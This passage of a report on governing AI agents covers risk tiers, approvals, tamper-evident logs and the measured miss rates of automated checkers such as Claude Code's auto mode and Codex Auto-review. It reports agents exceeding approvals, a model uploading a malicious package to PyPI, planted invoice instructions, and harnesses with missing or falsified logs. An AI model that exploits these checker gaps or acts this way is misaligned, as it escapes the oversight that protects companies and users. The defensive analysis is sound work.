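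The comparison with a person is less reassuring. A researcher who hadn't seen the labels rated 150 of the tools and matched the final label exactly on 60%. On 34 of the 150, the researcher's rating was at least two levels away. Most of those 34 tools had vaguely described access to personal, financial or health data, and the researcher rated them as riskier than their labels indicated. One person's ratings aren't definitive, but a two-level gap is large on a five-level scale and could move a tool from "act freely" to "wait for approval".

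Owiredu-Ashley's scale grades what an agent actually did during an attack.

| Level | What happened |
|---|---|
| L0 | No harmful effect |
| L1 | A control blocked the harmful action |
| L2 | The agent completed a reversible action that affected only the current user |
| L3 | The agent completed an irreversible action that affected only the current user |
| L4 | The effect reached another party, an external address or shared data |
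| L5 | The action expanded someone's privileges |
| L6 | The agent completed a chain of harmful actions of rising severity |

A program assigns these levels using a small table of the 24 tools' effects, the arguments and, where necessary, the state of the object being acted on. Three AI judges graded 188 of the same episodes from plain descriptions that left out words such as "reversible". They matched the program exactly on 86% to 97% of episodes, and their alpha was 0.91.

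The judges agreed much more than Li and colleagues found, but their task was easier. They knew what had happened, half of the episodes were harmless, and all of them came from one simulated office. No person graded the episodes, so the result shows that the judges could apply the written scale, but not that people would accept its order. All three judges also missed the escalating chains and scored them as L4.

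Li and colleagues rate opening a patient's record L3 because the data is sensitive, whereas Owiredu-Ashley's program rates every read-only tool L0. The L0 rating makes some sense for grading completed attacks, where the damage comes when the data leaves. Li and colleagues' approach suits a gate better, because the decision to allow a read comes before anyone knows what the agent will do with the data. Owiredu-Ashley's program also counts an action as harmful only if it advances the attacker's known goal, and a company deciding whether to allow a payment does not have that information.

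### The trouble with adding up ratings

It is tempting to combine the criteria into one score. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, do this for agents at financial institutions. They rate potential impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that a person approves every action. Each tool also adds points, from 0.5 for reading internal data to 5 for irreversible transactions such as wire transfers, up to a maximum of 20. The score is

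0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool points.

An agent must score at least 28.5 out of a possible 38 to be placed in the strictest tier, and at least 15.2 for the middle one. The formula rates whole agents, but its arithmetic would cause the same trouble if a company used it to rate single actions.

The limit on tool points prevents an agent from scoring high just because it has many harmless tools. Without the limit, an agent with 60 tools for reading internal documents would earn 30 points and could outrank an agent that makes trades. With it, tools can add no more than 8 to the final score, which isn't enough on its own to lift an agent out of the lowest tier. The drawback is that the same limit applies to dangerous tools. An agent with an impact of 9, four wire-transfer tools and a person approving every action scores 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 20 = 13.4, which puts it in the lowest tier. Agents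 in that tier need only a check on the distribution of their outputs before deployment, while agents in the strictest tier must pass tests against prompt injection.

Human approval of every action is a weaker reason to place the agent there if the approval is unreliable, and Anthropic's testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The score also counts human approval twice. Its example of an impact of 10 is direct access to a trading system without human confirmation, so the impact rating already includes autonomy before the formula multiplies by it.

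The deeper problem is that the ratings are ordinal, meaning they rank cases without measuring the distance between them. An impact of 8 is worse than an impact of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Suppose one agent has impact 8 and autonomy 2, and another has impact 4 and autonomy 5. Multiplying the ratings gives 16 for the first and 20 for the second, so the second looks riskier. Now suppose that level 4 stands for a loss of $10,000 and level 8 for a loss of $1 million. With those amounts in place of the impact ratings, the products are $2 million and $50,000, so the order reverses even though the judgments about each agent haven't changed.

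Multiplying a probability by a loss in dollars doesn't have this problem, because the distances between values are meaningful for both quantities. Where a company has such estimates, it should use them. Where it has only ratings, it is safer to set the level by the worst one, so that a low rating on one criterion can't cancel a high rating on another. Owiredu-Ashley's program works this way for single actions. It checks first for expanded privileges, then for effects on others, then for irreversibility, and assigns the level of the first match. Under this method, an action with five moderate ratings ranks no higher than an action with one, so a company may need to name a few combinations that deserve a higher tier.

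### How well models judge risk

Pan and colleagues have a model estimate risk as the agent works. Before each step, their system samples 200 possible outcomes, scores the cost of each and gives weight only to the worst 5%, so as to catch rare disasters. When they replaced this with an average, the share of successful attacks on an agent running Llama 3 70B rose from 43.5% to 69.75%, compared with 87.75% with no defence. On GPT-4o, however, the averaging version did worse than no defence at all, which makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to averaging. (The system also draws on a risk budget shared across steps, a method that a later section takes up.)

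On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for attacks on agents, Pan and colleagues report a miss rate of 3.93% and a false-block rate of 36.68% with GPT-4o. Neither rate measures quite what its name suggests. The false-block figures match the share of tasks that the agent failed to complete for any reason. They can't be counts of wrongly blocked actions, because Pan and colleagues also report a rate of 43.26% for the agent with no defence, when nothing could block its actions. The real false-block rate is therefore unknown, and the agent completed more tasks with the defence than without it.

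The miss rate equals the share of all attacks that succeeded. Without a defence, only 47.51% succeeded, so many of the "caught" attacks would have failed anyway. The system let through about 8% of the attacks that worked on the undefended agent, which is still a good result but twice the reported rate.

A model may take a risk that it can recognise. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this with 328 scenarios in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*. When given a general description of a risky action, models classed it as risky more than 98% of the time. When shown the full record of an agent taking that action, they recognised the risk in 60.3% to 88.4% of cases. When put in the agent's place just before the risky step, they acted safely in only 4.8% to 25.6% of cases.

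Those last figures look worse than figures for everyday behaviour would, because Tang and colleagues built the scenarios from runs in which agents had already done something risky. Every scenario was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored perfectly on recognition. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old.

Shang and colleagues' results from 2026 suggest that newer models do better, though the two tests differ too much for a direct comparison. Leading models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases where they could complete the request safely, and in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases where they could not and should have refused, asked or proposed something else. Models most often acted unsafely by missing the risk and carrying out the request, and they generally acted more safely when their written reasoning identified the danger. But Llama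 3.1 8B, a small model, acted unsafely about half the time even when its reasoning spelled out the consequences.

AI judges also made these ratings, but Shang and colleagues checked them against human ratings. On 84 actions, the human raters' agreement about whether an action was safe had an alpha of 0.759, and a panel of five AI judges matched the human label on 78.6%. A company that relies on a model to judge stakes should expect it to put some borderline actions in the wrong tier.

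### Who assigns the tier

The agent shouldn't rate the stakes of its own actions, because the mistake that leads it to a dangerous action will often lead it to rate that action as low-stakes too. An agent that confuses two suppliers with similar names will rate a payment to the wrong one as routine because it believes the payment is correct. An attacker who has planted instructions in an invoice can also tell the agent to give the payment a low rating.

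A model can also be wrong about its surroundings in a way that is convenient for it. In its assessment of several cybersecurity incidents from 2026, Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In the case that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. A model that mistakes the real internet for a simulation would presumably rate such an upload as harmless.

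The Philadelphia instructions also relied on self-labelling, though less obviously. They forbade the model to submit anything "destructive", so the model had to decide whether a false tip about a murder was destructive. A rule against submitting any form to an outside site would have left the model much less to decide.

Separating the job of judging actions from the job of proposing them helps even if the same model does both. Tang and colleagues had a second copy of the model criticise each proposed action, working partly from a general description of the situation. With GPT-4o, the share of scenarios handled safely rose from 9.1% to 72.3%, compared with 53.6% when they simply told the agent to be careful. The test included no harmless scenarios, so it doesn't show how often the critic would have objected to ordinary work. An agent's own opinion can still be useful if a company lets it ask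 for a higher tier but never a lower one. The list of tiers should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

Actions that don't fit the list should take the highest tier they might match, because an unnecessary check usually does less harm than a missed danger. If an action matches several entries, the strictest one applies. If the program can't find out whether a repository is public, it treats the upload as public. A new tool goes to the top tier until someone classifies it. The human rater in Li and colleagues' study followed a similar principle by giving vaguely described access to personal data a higher level.

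This default can overwhelm the reviewers if the company never updates its list. If 5% of an agent's 1,000 daily actions are unknown, reviewers have to check those 50 on top of the ten payments that need review. The company can avoid this by classifying each new kind of action promptly. Having too many categories can also cause problems, though. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* warns that coarse categories block safe actions, while very fine ones become a burden to maintain.

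### The supplier's bank details

The accounts agent now proposes to replace a supplier's bank account number with one that arrived by email. Suppose the company pays this supplier $30,000 a week, and the supplier would take six weeks to complain about missing payments.

| Criterion | What the change does |
|---|---|
| Reversibility | Anyone can restore the old number in seconds, but perhaps not the payments made in the meantime |
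| Blast radius | One record changes, and every later payment to the supplier depends on it |
| Money at risk | Nothing moves today, but $180,000 could go to the wrong account in six weeks |
| Sensitivity of data | Bank details are confidential, though here the danger lies in changing them |
| Effects on outsiders | The supplier goes unpaid and a stranger may receive the money |
| Permissions and monitoring | Later checks will compare payments with the new number and find that they match |

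Most automatic methods would underrate this action. The name "update_supplier" contains none of the dangerous keywords that Pan and colleagues list, so the tool would probably be rated medium under their rules, although the AI model that also scores each call might rate it higher. Under Narayanan and Nagaraj's categories, the tool would count as reversible write access, the same class as a tool that generates drafts. The action is L3 on Li and colleagues' scale because the change persists, and L4 on Owiredu-Ashley's because it alters shared data and affects another party.

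An action's arguments help in judging its stakes, since a new account number is more dangerous than a corrected postcode. Context helps further. A request that came by email just before a large payment matches the scam that the FBI and Wells Fargo describe. Even without those warning signs, a new account number belongs in the highest tier because of the payments that follow and because it corrupts the record that later checks rely on.

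Changing a supplier's phone number also belongs in the highest tier, for the same reason, even though it looks more innocent than changing the supplier's bank details. If the company checks new bank details by phoning the supplier on the number it has on file, an agent that changes the number on Monday has disabled the check on the bank details it changes on Tuesday.

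## What should each tier require before, during and after an action?

Putting a new bank account number in the highest tier protects people only if that tier has requirements. AWS's three tiers mainly specify who must know about an action or approve it. The table below gives a fuller set of requirements for the accounts agent. It splits the approval tier in two because a second approver is worth the extra work only for the largest risks. The figures are illustrative.

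| | Act freely | Act and notify | One approver | Two approvers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Read an invoice | Pay a known supplier $40 | Pay a known supplier $5,000 | Change bank details, or pay $400,000 |
| Credentials | Can read one mailbox | Can pay known suppliers up to $2,000 | Work for this payment only | Work for this action only, after both approvals |
| Checks beforehand | Fixed rules | Fixed rules and a permission checker | The same, then one person | The same, then two people who check different things |
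| Delay | None | One hour, with a way to cancel | Until approval, then the next payment run | Until both approvals, then the next day's run |
| If nobody answers | No answer needed | The payment goes out | A deputy gets the request, which expires after a day | The same |
| Log | Tool gateway's log | The same, matched with the bank's record | The same, plus a separate approval record | The same, plus the supplier's confirmation |
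| Later review | 2% sample | 10% sample | 25% sample | Every action, by someone who did not approve it |
| Recovery | None needed | Request a refund | Tested recall procedure | The same, plus a list of every payment affected |

### Narrow credentials and automatic checks

A credential is a key or token that lets the agent use a tool. A narrow credential limits the damage even if every later check fails. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, describes an invented firm whose agent needs to email only one outside lawyer but has permission to email anyone. The agent sends a document to a press address. A credential that worked only for the lawyer's address would have prevented this without using any reviewer's time.

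*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes similar limits on the company's own coding agents. The agents can reach expected websites, need approval for unfamiliar ones, and can't reach blocked ones. Administrators can enforce limits that users can't override.

Such limits can do much of the work. Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested a program that rules on an agent's actions before they run. Adding a sandbox to an otherwise identical version cut the share of successful attacks from 30.8% to 7.7%. (Jing modelled the sandbox's behaviour for the full test. Running 66 cases in the real one gave 7.6%, though the two often disagreed about individual cases.)

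The payment tool itself should refuse any large payment that arrives without a valid approval, because telling the agent to ask first is unreliable. Jing instructed three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, and they still allowed 78.1% of the dangerous actions. One model treated the words "please execute this" as approval.

Fixed rules and a permission checker come next because they use few resources per action. AWS recommends automated review to filter out clear violations, so that people see only the ambiguous cases.

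### When a second approver is worth having

In the earlier example, 1% of payments were bad and a $20 phone call to the supplier caught 90% of those, so the call is worthwhile on payments above about $2,200. A second approver can catch only the tenth of bad payments that the call missed. If the approver catches 90% of those, the second check is worthwhile above about $22,000.

That assumes the two approvers make unrelated mistakes. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its permission checker had let through. If the second approver likewise caught only 5% of the dangerous actions the first had let through, the break-even payment would rise to $400,000.

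*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that checks may fail together if they share a data source, a model or a mistaken assumption. Two managers who both read the agent's summary of an invoice share a data source. It would be better for one to phone the supplier while the other compares the invoice with the purchase order and the delivery note. Each should decide before seeing the other's answer. (Banks have long required two people to approve large payments, and a later section covers how that can fail.)

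Requiring more signatures doesn't always add approvers. Under the payment rule in *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a request from an AI assistant needs two of three signatures, and one must be the assistant's own. The other can come from the person who wants the work done or from an underwriter, a party that takes on some of the risk, so only one party besides the assistant has to agree. Jing cites a similar warning about agents that approve one another's requests, which amounts to letting them approve their own.

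*Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) requires more approvers, and a greater variety of them, as the risk of a change increases, and gives some of them a veto. A veto suits the change of bank details because the person who phoned the supplier and learned that its details had not changed should be able to block the update even if every other approver supports it.

### Approving the exact action

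Suppose a manager approves "pay Ames Paper $5,000", and someone changes Ames Paper's account number before the payment goes out. The payment still matches the words of the approval, but the money goes to somebody else. The approval should therefore specify the account number, amount and invoice, and the system should block any payment that doesn't match all three.

*HGC* (2026), a design for controlling agents from different providers, separates approval from sending. The system determines the exact content and destination of an action before deciding whether to allow it. Approval permits that one request to be sent at most once. Just before sending, the system checks the approval again and then uses up the permission. Without the single-use limit, an agent could pay the same invoice twice on one approval. In one test, Jing's system blocked only 77.8% of attacks before Jing made approvals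 single-use, and all of them afterward.

The approver also needs an accurate description of the action. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested a display that the agent can't alter, with 15 language models acting as approvers. The display raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test materials. People might respond differently because, unlike models, they get tired of reading the display.

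In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) measured how often the action Claude Code executed went beyond the one approved. The agent worked on ordinary tasks without malicious instructions, but Wang arranged each test environment so that an action could exceed its approval. Each test had 19 or 20 valid runs.

| What happened | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| An approved command led another process to read a file outside the approval | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
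| A saved approval from an earlier session allowed an action in a new one | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| The approved command's name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| A helper agent used the main agent's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The project's own automation added changes nobody had approved | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| The description of a command left out the file it touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
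| An approval for one tool allowed the use of another | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |

Wang's defence issues a token for each approval, using a secret key to compute a code from the person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. Before each call, a program checks these details and refuses the call if any don't match. This stops a different agent or session from using the approval. It doesn't help when an approved command has an unexpected effect, because the details still match.

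The figures in the third column come mostly from replaying recorded runs. Wang also ran six live tests of the session and helper-agent cases, and the defence blocked the action in all six. The agent didn't complete its task in any of them, so the tests don't show whether the defence would let legitimate work through.

The rates don't measure how often this happens in normal use, because Wang built the environments to expose gaps and tested only one product. They also depend on Wang's view of what each approval covered. Someone who clicks "always allow" may well want the rule to apply tomorrow, and then the product in the second row is working as intended. Wang also simulated the earlier session. The first and fifth rows are harder to dismiss, and Wang suggests checking what a project's automation will do before granting approval. For the accounts agent, this means looking up the real destination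 account before showing the request to a manager.

### Holding an action back

Under staged commitment, an agent prepares its work where it can't yet affect anyone outside, and a separate step releases the results. In *Cordon* (2026), the agent changes local files and data that the system can restore, while the system holds back emails, payments and other outside effects. If the work passes validation, the system keeps the local changes and releases the outside effects; otherwise, it discards both. The system can't roll back an email or payment after it has gone out.

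The accounts agent could do the same by adding payments to a batch that leaves at four o'clock, so that a clerk can remove a payment before then. The delay also gives time for new information to arrive, such as a call from the real supplier.

An approval may be out of date by the time the action runs. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, describes a team that has spent 9 credits of a daily limit of 10. Two agents each ask to transfer 1 credit. Either transfer would stay within the limit, but both together would bring the total to 11. Another transfer can also use up the remaining credit while a manager considers a request. The system can either check the limit again after the approval or reserve the credit while the manager decides. In Peng's tests, the system kept delayed approvals valid while unrelated transfers went ahead.

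The second check should look for changes that matter. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, point out that a harmless update and a serious one can both change a record's version number. The payment can still go out if someone corrects the supplier's postcode after the approval, but it needs a new approval if someone changes the account number. Cancelling the payment after any change would be safe but would create needless work.

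People also need a way to interrupt the agent, and a stop button must do more than end the conversation. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, sets out 30 design decisions for a harness, the program that runs an agent's tools and passes the results back to the model. One requirement is that no new tool call or request starts after a stop. Joshi's own harness failed 14 of the 30 items on the resulting checklist, including the one on stopping. Stopping the accounts agent should also freeze payments already in the batch, which would otherwise go out at four o'clock without further action by the agent.

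A lost connection raises a similar problem, because the agent may not know whether the bank received its payment request and could pay twice by resending it. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) treats the result as unknown and has the caller use a unique identifier to ask about the original request before sending anything again.

### When no approver answers

Most held actions should be refused if no reviewer responds. *Right to History* (2026) treats a request that times out as rejected. If a person approves in time, the action is checked again, because the agent's permissions may have changed while it waited. AWS advises passing a timed-out request to a second reviewer first, then falling back to a safe default. It also advises monitoring the length of the approval queue, which would reveal a shortage of reviewers before requests start to expire.

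Refusing an action can be riskier than allowing it. If the accounts agent asks to freeze a supplier's record because of suspected fraud and nobody answers for a day, several bad payments could go through. A temporary freeze is easy to undo, so the company could let it go ahead by default and alert someone. The company should make that choice in advance, so that the agent can't declare its own request urgent.

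The system should also check whether anyone is available to respond to an approval request. Joshi distinguishes work that a person is watching from work that starts on a schedule. An approval prompt is of little use at 3 a.m. if no one is there to see it, so an overnight agent should queue held actions for review in the morning.

Meanwhile, the agent can carry on with work that doesn't depend on the decision. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a system that saves the details of a held request and gives the agent an identifier for it, so the agent can do other tasks until it receives the decision. If a change to Ames Paper's bank details is waiting, the accounts agent can keep paying other suppliers, but it should hold payments to Ames Paper. Sending them to the new account could fund a fraud, and the old account may no longer exist.

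### Who writes the log

Logging assurance is how much reason there is to believe that a record of actions is complete, accurate and unaltered. It depends heavily on who writes the record.

| Record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own log | The request, the agent's stated reasons and the actions it reported | Anything the agent or its harness left out or made up |
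| The tool gateway's log | Every call that passed through the gateway | Calls by another route, and what the bank did with a request |
| The gateway's log matched with the bank's settlement record | Payments missing from either record | Actions that leave no outside receipt, such as reading a file |

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness wrote the record. This can leave gaps in the record even when nobody is dishonest. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent refused the reply and recorded neither the calls nor the refusal. In one set of tests, 19 of its 28 runs had replies that went unrecorded, either for this reason or for one other.

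Careful readers often miss altered records. Dai and colleagues altered records in one place and asked readers whether anything was wrong. The best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the unaltered ones. Human readers, by majority vote of three, flagged 37% and 10%.

A separate record worked much better. Dai and colleagues used a program the harness didn't control to log the harness's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. They compared the two records in both directions. With rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The tasks lasted at most seven minutes, so records of longer and messier work may be harder to match.

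A gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through, and the accounts agent's gateway would keep a similar separate log. The log would show that the agent asked the bank to pay, but not whether the bank did. The bank's settlement record lists the money that moved. A payment that appears only in the settlement record suggests that something bypassed the gateway. If a payment appears only in the log, it may have failed or still be pending.

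In an example from Zhao, an agent's log records three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four in the same period. All the log's signatures are valid. The extra email may have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent broke the rules. To avoid this, a company should give the agent its own account.

The comparison is also better at disproving a claim than at proving it. If the approval record is complete, a single payment with no approval disproves the claim that "a person approves every payment". To support that claim, the company needs evidence that no payment could have gone out unrecorded.

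The log should include the details that determine an action's effect, such as the account number. No one can tell from the entry "payment made" alone whether the payment matched its approval. AWS also wants a record of who made each approval decision, when and why. Joshi adds that the harness should log an action before running it, so that a crash leaves an unfinished entry for someone to investigate.

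### What a hash chain can prove

Append-only storage accepts new entries but refuses changes to old ones. A hash chain goes further by making changes detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data produces a different hash. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), each log entry contains a sequence number, the hash of the previous entry, and its own hash, which the system computes from both of these and the entry's contents. Here is a chain of three entries with invented hashes (real ones are much longer):

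| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice 1182 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Pay Ames Paper $40 | 7c1e | b403 |
| 3 | Pay Dale Freight $5,000 | b403 | 19fa |

If someone changes $40 to $400, entry 2 no longer matches the hash b403. If they replace that hash as well, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the link between entries 1 and 3.

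Someone who controls the whole log could recompute every hash from entry 2 onwards, unless the hashes require a secret key that the person doesn't have. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a keyed chain against five kinds of tampering, including changes, deletions and forgeries, and detected all 500 attempts. The logs had only ten entries each, but the method doesn't depend on length.

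Another protection is to give the latest hash to an outside party. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that if the company runs the append-only log itself, others still have to trust the company. An outside copy of the hash also shows whether someone has cut off the end of the log. *BioFirewall* (2026) explains that the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain, so entries 1 and 2 look normal without entry 3.

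None of this can prove that the log is complete. If the $5,000 payment never reaches the log, the next entry links to entry 2, every hash is correct, and the outside party receives a correct hash of an incomplete log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a design for tamper-evident logs, states that completeness is not one of its goals. Dai and colleagues showed the problem by making a harness leave out or invent messages as it wrote its record. All 28 false records passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but the separate record kept by Dai and colleagues exposed them all.

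Log entries can also disappear by accident. Jing found that 9.66% of records were lost without an error message when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. The gateway should therefore use a single writer to put entries in order, and engineers should test it under a realistic load.

### Reviewing what the agent did

After the action, reviewers need to check only a random sample from the lower tiers, for the reasons given earlier. In the top tier, someone who didn't approve the action should check every case against the outside records. Some cases may be simple to check, but when an agent has worked for hours, the reviewer may have to find an important decision in the middle of a very long log.

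*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI monitors could find these decisions and the evidence for them. Its benchmark has 300 software examples in three equal groups. In the first group, the researchers removed requirements from a task document, and the monitor had to find behaviour in the code that the document no longer specified. In the second, they changed the software's behaviour in ways that its existing tests didn't catch. The third used real sessions, cut off before the user objected to something the agent had done.

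Researchers compared giving a monitor the original material with giving it an organised version, called an evidence-grounded behaviour graph, which groups related pieces of evidence and links each one to its source. For a session log, the graph connects what the user asked for, what the agent did and how the agent described it. Building the graph needs no extra training and no AI model.

On average across the eight models tested, monitors cited at least one correct piece of evidence in about 56% of real sessions, up from about 51%. The score for locating changed code improved more, from 0.41 to 0.56 out of 1. The score for identifying the decision the user needed to check rose only from 0.42 to 0.47, so monitors still missed or misunderstood many decisions even with the evidence in order.

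For three of the models, the share of real sessions with correct evidence fell from 67% in the shortest third of logs to 42% in the longest third, where the graph raised it to about 53%. Sun and colleagues also added the method to OpenAI's Codex for five research tasks. Codex disclosed the important problem in all five tasks with the method and in none without it. In one task, a connection test had passed using saved responses, although nobody had contacted the live service. Five chosen cases can't show how often this would happen, and the benchmark measured AI monitors rather than people. But the method seems useful for deciding which parts of a long log a person should read first.

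OpenAI similarly uses an AI agent when its security software reports unusual behaviour by Codex. The agent examines the user's request, the tool calls and the approvals, then passes its analysis to the security team. The team should check that analysis against the sources, because AI readers in Dai and colleagues' tests overestimated by 18 to 55 percentage points how much of their evidence had support beyond the agent's own words.

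### Recovery that someone has tried

A payment is rarely strictly reversible. The company can ask for the money back, but this is a new action that depends on the bank and the recipient. Engineers call such a step a compensating action, and *POLAR* (2026) describes an earlier system that plans these steps before the work begins. A refund may repair most of the damage, but it can arrive too late for the company to make payroll.

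Little published work on agents addresses recovery. Of the 435 works coded in *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state over time, only 27 offered any way to roll back. The survey recommends linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. If Ames Paper's account number turns out to be false, the company can then list every payment that used it and work out how much money to recover.

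A company should practise its recovery procedure before relying on it. It could change a test supplier's bank details, make three $1 payments, and ask the finance team to find and reverse them. If the team needs four days but the bank can recall payments only within one day, the action belongs in a higher tier than the written procedure suggested.

### Storage, privacy and delay

A second record takes more storage, though perhaps less than one might expect. Dai and colleagues' separate record needed about 1.08 times the space of the records it checked, but in practice it took 2.78 times as much because two harnesses rewrote their whole file at every step and the researchers kept each version. Searching can also slow down. With 50,000 lines in the log, Jing's two kinds of query took 0.16 and 0.68 seconds. An accounts agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and writes four lines for each would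 reach that size in under two weeks, so a company that needs to search months of activity should use a proper database.

The privacy risk is harder to reduce, because a complete log of an agent that reads invoices or health records becomes another copy of that data. Zhao recommends that the independent record contain only the fields needed to check the rules, with limits on who can access them and how long the company keeps them. *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain remains valid. But if a hash covers only a short account number, someone can still recover the number by hashing every possibility until one matches.

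Delay can cost more than the review itself. A supplier might offer 2% off for payment within ten days, which is $8,000 on a $400,000 bill, so the approval request should show the deadline. When many similar actions are due together, approving them as a group can save time without making the approval less strict. One of Zhao's example policies lets a person approve several documents for one recipient at once, with each document listed exactly. A payment run could work the same way, with every account number and amount listed.

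Companies spend some of their logging money on records that nobody reads. These can help investigators after a loss, but they won't help anyone catch the loss sooner. Matching records against each other is a good place to start because a program can do it every night, and people then need to investigate only the differences. Dai and colleagues discovered SWE-agent's missing calls this way, in records that looked complete.

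## How well do automated checkers separate dangerous actions from routine ones?

A company that puts a permission checker in its middle tiers needs to know how many dangerous actions get past it and how much ordinary work it stops. The best evidence comes from two products that write and run software, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both companies report that their checkers stop most dangerous actions, but in outside researchers' tests, the same products let most unauthorised actions through. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the tests had the checkers make different judgments and some actions never reach a checker.

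### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls its system auto mode. Suppose a user asks Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a project's code). The agent lists the branches, edits a cleanup script in the project folder, and then runs a command that deletes branches from the team's shared server.

Listing the branches changes nothing, so auto mode allows it without a check. It also allows the edit to the script, because the team can use version control to inspect and undo changes in the project folder. The deletion goes to the checker, as do most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Users can write rules that let particular commands skip the checker, but auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as one that allows any Python program.

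Claude Code's checker works in two stages. A model first gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt, and any action it clears runs at once. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding. Anthropic uses a deletion of remote branches as an example of what the checker should block, since the request was vague, the loss would be permanent, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent then receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

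The checker reads the user's messages, the agent's actions and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations and also the results that tools return, which might contain an attacker's text. A separate program scans those results for planted instructions and warns the agent about them. When Anthropic tested a checker that also received explanations and results, it did worse on overeager actions. When the checker received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

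### How Auto-review decides

Codex's first safeguard is a sandbox, where the agent can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands without asking. It has to request permission for anything else, such as contacting a blocked website or changing a file in another folder. According to *Auto-review*, a page of OpenAI's Codex documentation, a second Codex agent then approves or denies the request in place of a person.

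This checker receives more information than Anthropic's. It reads the user's messages, the tool results and the updates the agent shows the user, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts, but rarely does. If it denies a request, Codex instructs the agent not to seek the same outcome by a workaround. Three denials in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's turn. The user can override a denial for one exact action, but the checker reviews the retry and can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

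In the snapshot of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stay inside the sandbox and the other 720 go to the checker. The checker approves 713 and denies 7. The agent finds a safer route after four of the denials and stops to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of 3.

The seven denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions but only 0.07% of all actions, so the checker looks fourteen times stricter when its denials are measured against reviewed actions alone. The example also doesn't show how many of the seven were dangerous, or whether any of the 713 were.

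### What the companies measured

In March 2026, Anthropic published separate results for each stage of its checker.

| | False blocks, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only actions that the first has flagged, so it can release an action but can't catch one that the first stage let through. On 10,000 ordinary actions, it cuts false blocks from 850 to 40. But it also releases about five of the 52 overeager actions that the first stage would have stopped.

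That is a sensible trade for a coding agent that runs hundreds of commands an hour, but a company could make a different one for its top tier. If the accounts agent proposes ten large payments a day, the stricter first stage would wrongly stop fewer than one of them, and a person could look at whatever it flags. (The rates come from coding, so the company would need to measure its own.)

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate on overeager actions could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which may be harder for a checker to catch too.

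OpenAI's checker stopped 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions, but Trębacz and colleagues don't give the number of cases. It stopped 99.3% of actions that resulted from prompt injection when they counted only running an attacker's code, leaking secrets and uploading data to outsiders. The rate fell to 90.2% when they added destructive deletions and data tampering, although they judged that most of the additional misses were not serious enough to block.

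In a test for false blocks, the checker accepted 99.1% of requests that OpenAI's staff had approved. Some of the remaining 0.9% may have been correct refusals, because people also approve dangerous actions, so the false-block rate could be lower than 0.9%.

Anthropic later paid Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, to run tougher tests. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the checker, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried new attacks that Anthropic had not seen. The improved checker caught about half of the attacks that the old version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version would have caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

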